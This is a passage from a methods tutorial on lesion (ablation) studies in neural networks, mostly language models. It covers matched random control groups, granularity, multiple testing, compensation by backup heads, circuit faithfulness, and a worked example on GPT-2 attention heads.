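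*Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* (2020) shows how the choice of score can reverse such a comparison. It examines nine "controller" units and ten "integrator" units in a recurrent language model, which reads text one word at a time. It compares removing each group with removing random groups of the same size from the same layer of 650 units. Averaged over all words, removing the controllers harmed predictions more than removing random units, and removing the integrators harmed them less. For the last word of a sentence, the order was reversed, so an analyst who used only the average would have dismissed the integrators.

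A third option is to cluster units by what they contribute to the output. Dixit and colleagues did this with a network of 1,987 filters that generates faces. They mapped each filter's contribution to every pixel of 32 faces and grouped filters whose maps were strongly correlated. Removing one cluster turned brown hair blond, and removing another changed a smile with teeth into a smile with closed lips. Removing the eye and teeth clusters together also closed the lips, but it produced a dark shape around the eyes.

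These lesions are easy to interpret because the damage is visible, but they illustrate the grouping more than they test it. The filters' contributions were themselves measured by lesioning, so removing filters that contribute to teeth should affect teeth. Dixit and colleagues chose this clustering method after three others proved ineffective, and they show no lesions of random groups for comparison. They also ignored the sign of the correlations, so a group can contain both a filter that darkens a region and one that brightens it, and removing both could leave the region unchanged.

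### Groups found by a search

The weight masks that Csordás and colleagues trained also define groups. Unlike ranking, training a mask accounts for combinations from the start, but it can find a subnetwork that the intact network does not use for the task.

A random mask of the same size is too weak a control for a mask trained to perform the task, because it will almost certainly fail. A better control is to run the same search on a different network, for instance by training a mask of the same size on a network with shuffled weights. If that mask also performs the task, the original mask's success reflects the power of the search rather than the organisation of the trained network.

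### Drawing random groups of the same size

Random groups show how much damage to expect from removing a given number of units. Morcos and colleagues removed units from image networks in random order until none were left, using ten different orders per network. Networks that had memorised randomly assigned labels lost accuracy much sooner than those trained on the true labels. Networks trained with dropout lost little accuracy until the share of units removed exceeded the share that dropout had switched off during training. Because the expected damage varies between networks, the random groups have to come from the same network as the selected group.

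They should also come from the same layers. Suppose a network has three layers of 1,000 neurons, and an analyst has selected 60 neurons: five from the first layer, 15 from the second and 40 from the third. Removing them lowers accuracy by 10 points. In this network, removing a random neuron costs on average 0.5 points in the first layer, 0.1 in the second and 0.025 in the third, and these costs add up. (Morcos and colleagues also found that early layers were more sensitive.)

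| Random groups of 60 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Expected drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn from the whole network | 20 | 20 | 20 | 12.5 points |
| Drawn layer by layer to match | 5 | 15 | 40 | 5 points |

The selected group looks harmless compared with random neurons from the whole network, but it does twice as much damage as the matched groups usually do. Comparing with random neurons can also make a group's effect look too large. If the analyst had selected 40 neurons from the first layer and five from the third, a drop of 20 points would look severe beside the 12.5 for random neurons, but matched groups would lose 21.6 points on average.

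To draw one matched group, the analyst picks five neurons at random from the 995 unselected ones in the first layer, 15 from the second layer and 40 from the third, then lesions them with the same replacement value on the same test data. Suppose the analyst does this 199 times and three of the groups lower accuracy by 10 points or more. Counting the selected group, the probability of a result this extreme is (3 + 1)/(199 + 1) = 2%. With three random groups, the lowest possible probability is 1/4, and it takes 19 groups to reach 5%. AlKhamissi and colleagues drew three per model and Jamaa and colleagues drew 15, so both relied on combining several models, which supports a claim about models in general more than about any one of them.

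Lesioning a large random group can do so much general damage that the result looks little different from lesioning the selected group. If both lesions reduce the network to chance, the comparison is uninformative. The analyst should therefore repeat the comparison at several group sizes and report all the results.

If lesioning the selected group does more damage than lesioning matched random groups, the selected group is important, but it may not be specific to the task. To test for specificity, the analyst runs the same lesions on a second task. For example, lesioning the selected group might lower the score by 10 points on the first task and 9 on the second, while lesioning matched random groups lowers it by 5 on each. The extra damage is then 5 points on the first task and 4 on the second, so only 1 point is specific to the first task.

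The comparison also doesn't show that every member belongs in the group. If lesioning just five of the 60 neurons would cause all the damage, the other 55 will still appear to contribute. The analyst can find the neurons that don't contribute by restoring a few at a time, starting with those that had the lowest scores, and checking whether performance returns. This test needs care when neurons are interchangeable, because restoring any one of them brings the ability back.

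## Checking whether a result depends on the granularity

Even when lesioning a group of units does more damage than lesioning matched random groups, the group's score may depend on how the analyst divided the network. Seven checks can expose this and related faults. Their order matters because a fault found early, such as heads that can replace one another, changes which units the later checks have to cover.

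### One level up and one level down

The analyst first repeats the lesions with coarser and finer units, keeping the prompts, replacement value and score the same. For attention heads in GPT-2 small, the coarser unit is an attention block of 12 heads, and the finer unit can be one of the 64 numbers that a head produces. If heads are a suitable unit, most of the important heads should lie in important blocks, and most of the important numbers should lie in important heads.

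Suppose ten heads and three blocks pass the test, and the three blocks contain 36 heads in total. If the ten heads were drawn at random, an average of 2.5 would fall in those blocks, and eight or more would do so in about one of every 4,000 draws. Some overlap is guaranteed, however, because removing a block also removes its heads, so the cases where the head and block results differ are more informative.

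| Result | Likely reason | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The block's loss is far above the sum of its heads' losses | The heads can replace one another | Lesion the block's heads in groups |
| A head does harm but its block does not | Another head in the block opposes it | Lesion pairs of heads in the block |
| One head's loss equals the block's | That head does the work | Keep the head as the unit |
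| A head does harm but none of its 64 numbers does | The head spreads the information out | Keep the head, or look for a direction |

The first row compares the loss from lesioning the whole block with the sum of the losses from lesioning each head, because many small losses can add up even when no head takes over for another. If lesioning each of twelve heads alone lowers the score by 0.05, those losses fully account for a drop of 0.6 when the whole block is lesioned.

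When the unit is a layer, the coarser unit should often be a pair of neighbouring layers. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added to the residual stream. The two contributions had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, so if they are equally long, the second layer removes about a fifth of what the first one added. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion.

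Silencing one layer therefore also removes the correction it would have caused, so the lesion measures only what is left after the layer's effect and the correction partly cancel. Patrawala and colleagues measured directions in the stream, not performance on a task, so an analyst still has to lesion the pair to see how much the cancellation affects a score. They found no such pattern in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models.

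### Units of unequal size

A coarse unit can rank first only because it contains more of the network. To detect this, the analyst divides each loss by the number of weights removed and checks whether the ranking changes. This table uses the weight counts of GPT-2 small, excluding biases, and the losses are invented.

| Unit | Weights | Loss | Loss per million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP block | 4,718,592 | 12 points | 2.5 points |
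| Attention head | 196,608 | 2 points | 10 points |
| MLP neuron | 1,536 | 0.05 points | 33 points |

The order reverses completely between loss per unit and loss per weight. Loss per unit shows which single lesion does the most harm, while loss per weight shows where the ability is most concentrated. An analyst who writes that the MLP block "matters most" should say which of these they mean.

Dividing by size also magnifies measurement error most for the smallest units. An error of 0.02 points becomes 0.1 points per million weights for the head but 13 for the neuron. The neuron in the table may also have the largest effect of thousands, while the block is one of only 12.

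Comparisons between units of different sizes are fairer when each lesion removes the same number of weights. In GPT-2 small, one attention head has as many weights as 128 MLP neurons, and 24 heads have as many as one MLP block. The analyst can therefore compare the effect of removing a head with the effects of removing the 128 highest-ranked neurons in a block and 128 random ones. If removing the head does more harm than removing either group, its rank is not due to its size.

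### The number of tests

If no unit has any effect, testing 144 heads at the 5% level still produces about seven false positives, and testing 36,864 neurons produces about 1,843. The simplest correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. The table shows how many prompts are then needed for an 80% chance of detecting a lesion that lowers the score by 0.1 on average, when its effect has a standard deviation of 1 across prompts.

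| Units tested | Threshold | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 790 |
| 144 heads | 0.00035 | 1,950 |
| 36,864 neurons | 0.0000014 | 3,220 |

Correcting for the number of neurons makes the threshold almost 37,000 times stricter but requires only about four times as many prompts. A bigger problem is that many fine units act on few prompts. If a neuron lowers the score by 1 on one prompt in 100, its effect has an average of 0.01 and a standard deviation of about 0.1, so detecting it takes about as many prompts as in the last row. If the neuron acts on one prompt in 1,000, detecting its effect takes roughly 32,000 prompts.

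Comparing against random control groups takes much more computation under this correction. With $n$ random groups, the lowest possible probability is $1/(n+1)$, so reaching the threshold takes at least 2,879 random groups for each head and 737,279 for each neuron. Random groups are therefore better for confirming results on a few selected groups than for screening every unit.

A less strict method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those reported. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) used it to test whether 81 directions in four language models respond when an earlier part of the model is disturbed. At a rate of 5%, 68 passed, and about three of those could be false. Six of the 13 that failed narrowly missed the threshold, so failing a corrected test is not evidence that a unit does nothing.

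Stroke researchers have the same problem when they test every small volume of the brain separately. In *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*, Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016) call the need to control false positives a main drawback of such methods. They divided each hemisphere into eight regions instead, which reduces the number of tests but hides any organisation within a region.

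### Stability of the ranking

A ranking may also depend on which prompts the analyst used. To check this, the analyst splits the prompts in half at random, ranks the units on each half and counts how many of the top ten appear in both. For two unrelated rankings of 144 heads, the average overlap would be 0.7 heads. If the overlap is low, the ranking is mostly noise, and using more prompts should increase the overlap. A correlation across all 144 heads is less useful, because many heads do almost nothing and their order is random even if both halves agree on the top ten.

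The next split is by type of prompt. If the rankings agree within each type but not between types, the result applies only to the prompts that produced it. The best-known circuit in GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification (IOI), which means completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Miller and colleagues found that this circuit reproduced the model's behaviour better when the repeated name came first in the opening clause than when it came second.

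Replacement values taken from other prompts add noise too. *The Hydra Effect* used values from 15 alternative prompts because the effect of a lesion varied substantially from one prompt to the next.

If a search procedure chose the units, the analyst should run it again on fresh prompts. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC three times under each condition of a copying task and got different edges each time. They suggest keeping only the edges that appear in most runs. Moving ACDC's threshold one step up or down also changed the size of their circuits by a factor of two to three.

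Comparing networks trained from different random starts requires another measure, because head 7 of layer 9 in one network does not correspond to the head with the same number in another. The analyst can compare how many heads matter, how deep they are and which tokens they attend to.

### Compensation

An important unit can get a low score because other parts of the network make up for its loss within the same forward pass. This shows up as a gap between the unit's direct effect and its lesion effect. The direct effect is what the unit's output adds to the logit of the correct token without passing through any later component. The lesion effect also includes how all later components respond to the lesion. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and silencing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3.

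*The Hydra Effect* compared the direct effects of whole layers with the total effects of silencing them, using a 32-layer Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters and 1,209 factual prompts. In one example, silencing the attention block in layer 18 made the one in layer 20 contribute more. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the drop in the logit. The compensation was most regular at layer 23, where a linear fit on the direct effects explained 92% of its variance. DeepMind had trained the model without dropout, so dropout cannot be the cause.

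Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single heads in several models, using up to a million tokens of ordinary text. The compensation was partial on average, but it varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the loss.

Some of it did not come from any head or neuron. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the smaller divisor $S'$ amplifies everything that remains:

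$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, even if no other component responds. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure only as a rough indication. They recommend either freezing the divisor during the lesion or avoiding zero as a replacement value, because zero changes the stream's length most.

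Individual neurons accounted for much of the rest. In Llama-7B, a single neuron in the last MLP block compensated for at least 10% of a head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases examined. But different neurons compensated on different prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens.

Rushing and Nanda argue that partial compensation rarely changes which units belong in a circuit, because a few units matter far more than the others. Such changes are more likely for units near the cut-off and for narrow tasks where compensation is almost complete, such as IOI. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that silencing the three main heads that supply the name changes the model's preference for the correct name by only 0.28, from 2.57. Silencing them together with eight known backup heads does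 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate lesions.

Their method for finding backups starts from a set of units $S$ that the analyst already considers important. It lesions every other unit $u$ twice, once with $S$ intact and once with $S$ removed, and ranks the units by how much their effect grows:

$$\text{growth}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \text{ with } S \text{ removed}) - \mathcal{E}(u \text{ with } S \text{ intact})$$

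Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the size of the change in the model's output. A known backup head ranked above a head not known to be one 94% of the time, compared with 60% when heads were ranked by single lesions. When Gong and colleagues removed other groups of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths, the figure fell to 40%, so the method responds to the particular heads removed. It still produces false positives near the top of the ranking, and it requires the analyst to have found the right starting set.

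Ahmad and colleagues dispute that such units are dormant until a lesion activates them. In each of four models, they disturbed, at several strengths, the one or two neurons that account for about half of the model's preference between "true" and "false". A backup that switches on should stay flat until the disturbance is large enough and then rise, but most of the units they tested changed linearly from the start. Of the 68 that responded reliably, 52 were counterweights, which already opposed the main neurons in the intact model and opposed them less when those neurons were weakened.

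This is good evidence for those units, because the lines also predicted the results at held-out intermediate strengths. It does not show how common counterweights are, because Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), silencing ten heads in GPT-2 XL produced 0.97 logits of compensation. Reduced opposition from known suppressing heads accounted for 0.32 logits, changes in the other heads and MLP blocks for 0.51, and the rescaling for the remaining 0.14. The 0.51 is a net change over many components, so it may include further counterweights.

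Someone who wants to delete an ability needs to know whether a component is a true backup or a counterweight. A backup has to be in the lesioned group, but a counterweight opposes the ability, so removing it as well could strengthen what remains. Partial lesions at three or four strengths can help tell the two apart. The check is also worth repeating after any further training. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that compensation for one head increased with fine-tuning on the task.

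### Whether the chosen units reproduce the behaviour

The sixth check keeps the chosen units and lesions everything else. If performance collapses, the analysis has missed something the task requires. But the result depends on whether the analyst lesions components or edges.

The original IOI study described its circuit as a set of edges at particular tokens but tested it by silencing components. In that test, the circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for the correct name. When Miller and colleagues instead lesioned the edges outside the circuit, at the tokens the study had specified, the median share kept rose to well over 100%. The circuit favoured the correct name more strongly than the whole model did, so the lesion must have removed something that works against the correct answer.

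The averaging method also affects the result. Suppose the full model's preference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.25 = 89%. Averaging the per-prompt percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 138%. Miller and colleagues found a similar difference for the IOI circuit. They also found that the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

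Makou and colleagues scored the same circuits twice, once keeping only the selected edges and once keeping every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. The second, coarser test gave scores up to 85 percentage points higher. A circuit described as a set of edges should therefore be judged by lesioning edges.

More than one circuit can pass this test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example with two nodes, A and B, either of which is enough to produce the behavior. A alone, B alone and both together all pass, and choosing the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between A and B. Lesioning one node at a time settles the choice, because only the circuit with both nodes keeps working when either one is removed, as the full network does.

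*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) listed every candidate circuit in small networks and found several that reproduced the behaviour without error. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of a selected group of neurons in pretrained language models from three families. Alternative groups were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high. Replacing the same neurons' values with zeros and with resampled values also gave completely conflicting results.

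*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) measures how different two circuits are using the same overlap ratio as Hanna and colleagues. Two 100-edge circuits that share 20 edges have 180 distinct edges in total, so their overlap is 20/180 ≈ 0.11. If both preserve nearly all of the model's accuracy on a task, the analyst has found two circuits for that task, but they may implement the same mechanism.

Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits with different edges implement different mechanisms. They compared 75 circuits from five Pythia models on the task of copying a word from earlier in a sequence, using words from different frequency bands. Circuits for rare and common words had different edges, which suggested specialisation, but edges found with one band also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits'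 performance. As a control, they trained small transformers to follow two rules that used different components, and the same tests detected the difference. Before claiming two mechanisms, an analyst should therefore run each circuit on the other's inputs.

These tests are still needed when a method does well on a benchmark. Makou and colleagues report that a version of EAP-IG, which estimates the effects of edges from gradients, has the best average performance on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025). On their own copying task, however, EAP-IG recovered only 2–15% of the accuracy of the models larger than 160 million parameters, while ACDC recovered 79–99% with circuits of the same size. They attribute this to EAP-IG ranking each edge separately, so the edges it selects may not connect.

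### Networks too small to generalise from

In a small network, a single unit can matter a great deal to one task by chance. This can make a double dissociation misleading, although it is one of the strongest arguments for specialisation. In a double dissociation, one lesion harms task A but not task B, and another does the reverse. Zavaglia and colleagues warn that double dissociations can also mislead in brains, because regions interact.

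Suppose both tasks depend on every neuron. A neuron's contributions to the two tasks vary independently, with a standard deviation equal to their mean, and the contributions to each task total about 100 points. The analyst removes a random fifth of the neurons.

| Neurons | Removed | Average loss on each task | Standard deviation of the difference between the losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 20 points | 20 points |
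| 1,000 | 200 | 20 points | 2 points |

In the smaller network, the two losses differ by more than 20 points in about a third of the lesions, and either task can have the larger loss. An analyst who tries all 45 pairs of neurons will probably find what looks like a double dissociation. In the larger network, a difference of that size would be ten standard deviations from zero.

To check whether a difference comes from chance, the analyst can train the network again with other random starts and more neurons. A chance difference should shrink as the network grows, while real specialisation should persist. A larger network does not always spread its work more evenly, and Dixit and colleagues found the opposite in their digit networks. The account of the self-inhibiting neuron in the Space Invaders player also rests on a single evolved network of 19 neurons, so it shows what can happen in such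 a network but not how often it happens.

Large models can have the same problem. If only ten of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small affect a task, removing two of them is like removing two neurons from the smaller network in the table. Most analysts cannot retrain a language model, but many can repeat the analysis on models of other sizes from the same family. Makou and colleagues did this with five Pythia models and found that the smallest differed from the other four on several measures.

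### An imagined study of attention heads

Suppose an analyst claims that a few heads in GPT-2 small tell the verb whether its subject is singular or plural, as in "The keys to the cabinet". The score is the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one, and the intact model averages 3.0. The analyst has 2,000 prompts for ranking heads and another 2,000 for testing them, and proceeds as follows:

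1. Lesion all 144 heads and all 12 attention blocks. If a block's loss far exceeds the sum of its heads' losses, search that block for interchangeable heads. Here six heads pass. The block in layer 6 costs 0.6 while its heads add up to 0.1, and lesions of groups within it reveal three heads that can replace one another.
2. If units differ in size, compare them with random groups that match them in size and layer. The three heads in layer 6 do more harm together than random trios from that layer.
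3. Test the selected heads again on the unused prompts, and drop any that fail. Five of the six single heads pass again, and so does the trio.
4. Remove the selected heads and lesion each remaining one. If a head's effect grows, use partial lesions to see whether it is a backup, and add it if so. This adds two heads, for a total of ten.
5. Keep the selected heads and lesion all the others. If the score collapses, claim only that the heads contribute. Here the score is 2.4, or 80% of the original.
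6. Repeat the search on new prompts. If another group works equally well, do not call either one "the" circuit. The second search also finds ten heads, seven of them the same, and they work as well as the first ten.
7. Repeat the analysis on a larger model of the same family. If the pattern disappears, limit the claim to the model studied. In GPT-2 Medium, a similar number of heads matters, at similar relative depths.

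The first six rows of the table are the six choices that Miller and colleagues list as defining a lesion of a circuit. The other rows record what the checks require.

| What to state | In this study |
|---|---|
| Granularity | Attention heads, also tested as blocks |
| Component or edge | Whole outputs of heads |
| Replacement value | Each head's mean over the ranking prompts |
| Tokens | All tokens |
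| Direction | Damage to a normal run, not repair of an altered one |
| What was lesioned | The selected heads, then all the other heads |
| Score and averaging | Difference in logits, averaged before taking percentages |
| Size of the units | 196,608 weights per head, with random groups from the same layers |
| Tests and threshold | 156 in the first round, so 0.05/156 = 0.00032 |
| Stability | Five of six single heads passed on new prompts |
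| Compensation | Two backup heads found after removing the others |
| Alternative groups | A second group of ten, with an overlap of 7/13 = 0.54 |
| Models | GPT-2 small, repeated in GPT-2 Medium |
| Claim | These ten heads are enough for 80% of the score when the other heads keep their mean outputs, and they are not the only such group |
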